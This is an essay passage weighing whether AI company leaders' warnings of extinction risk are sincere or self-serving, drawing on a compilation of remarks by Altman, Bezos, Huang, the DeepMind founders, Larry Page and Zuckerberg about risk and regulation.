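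Many experts in the survey distrusted the executives, but computer scientists have no special knowledge of executives' motives. The question was also about calls for regulation, not warnings of extinction. In 2023 Altman asked for regulation in Washington but threatened to leave Europe over regulation there. A professor who noticed this could reasonably call him disingenuous about regulation and still believe that he feared AI.

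Lovely compiled his collection after writing an essay on whether the talk of AI doom was a Big Tech conspiracy. The remarks he gathered suggest that it wasn't. If warnings of extinction were good for business, leaders of the largest companies would have had a reason to give them, but most had played the danger down. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord killing everyone "overhyped" in 2018, and said in 2023 that AI was much more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. Jensen Huang compared AI to a microwave oven.

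This argument works better against the idea of an industry-wide conspiracy than against suspicion of particular laboratories. Amazon and Nvidia already had enormous businesses in 2023 and could only lose from public alarm. But a young laboratory had to persuade investors and researchers that its technology would change the world, and a frightening prediction might have helped.

The timing of the warnings is better evidence of sincerity. Several founders expressed fear before they had a product to advertise, as Altman did in his 2015 essay. The founders of DeepMind refused to sell their laboratory unless the buyer guaranteed that an independent ethics board would oversee any human-level AI they built. They risked losing a deal over this condition, which Zuckerberg rejected when he was interested in buying the company. An early warning could still have helped to recruit worried researchers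 or attract donors. But if the warnings were mainly marketing, they should have become louder as OpenAI and Anthropic gained more to sell. Instead, both Altman and Amodei became quieter about the danger up to the end of 2024.

Sincere fear doesn't have to lead to support for rules, either. Several sources that Lovely considers independent of one another say Google co-founder Larry Page thinks AI could kill everyone but sees superintelligence as the next step in evolution. He has reportedly dismissed attempts to prevent extinction as "speciesist". In the earlier model of when a rule is worth having, Page might assign a high probability to catastrophe but consider the loss close to zero.

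Playing down AI's risks can also serve a company's interests. Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which Lovely quotes, describes a 2014 dinner at which Zuckerberg tried to persuade Musk that his warnings made little sense. Zuckerberg did this partly because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world with AI. But he also invited AI researchers, who argued that DeepMind's systems were useless outside simple games and that superintelligence was still far off. Those arguments were reasonable at the time, so he may have both believed them and found them convenient.

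Zuckerberg's later remarks suggest that his opposition to regulation doesn't depend entirely on believing AI is safe. In 2016, he compared people who worried about AI to someone in the 1800s worrying about plane crashes, and said that people had developed planes first and dealt with safety afterwards. By April 2024, he claimed only that nothing the field would work on in the next year came close to an existential risk. By 2026, he took some risks seriously enough to delay a model, but he still opposed compulsory limits. Further concern might therefore not change his position.
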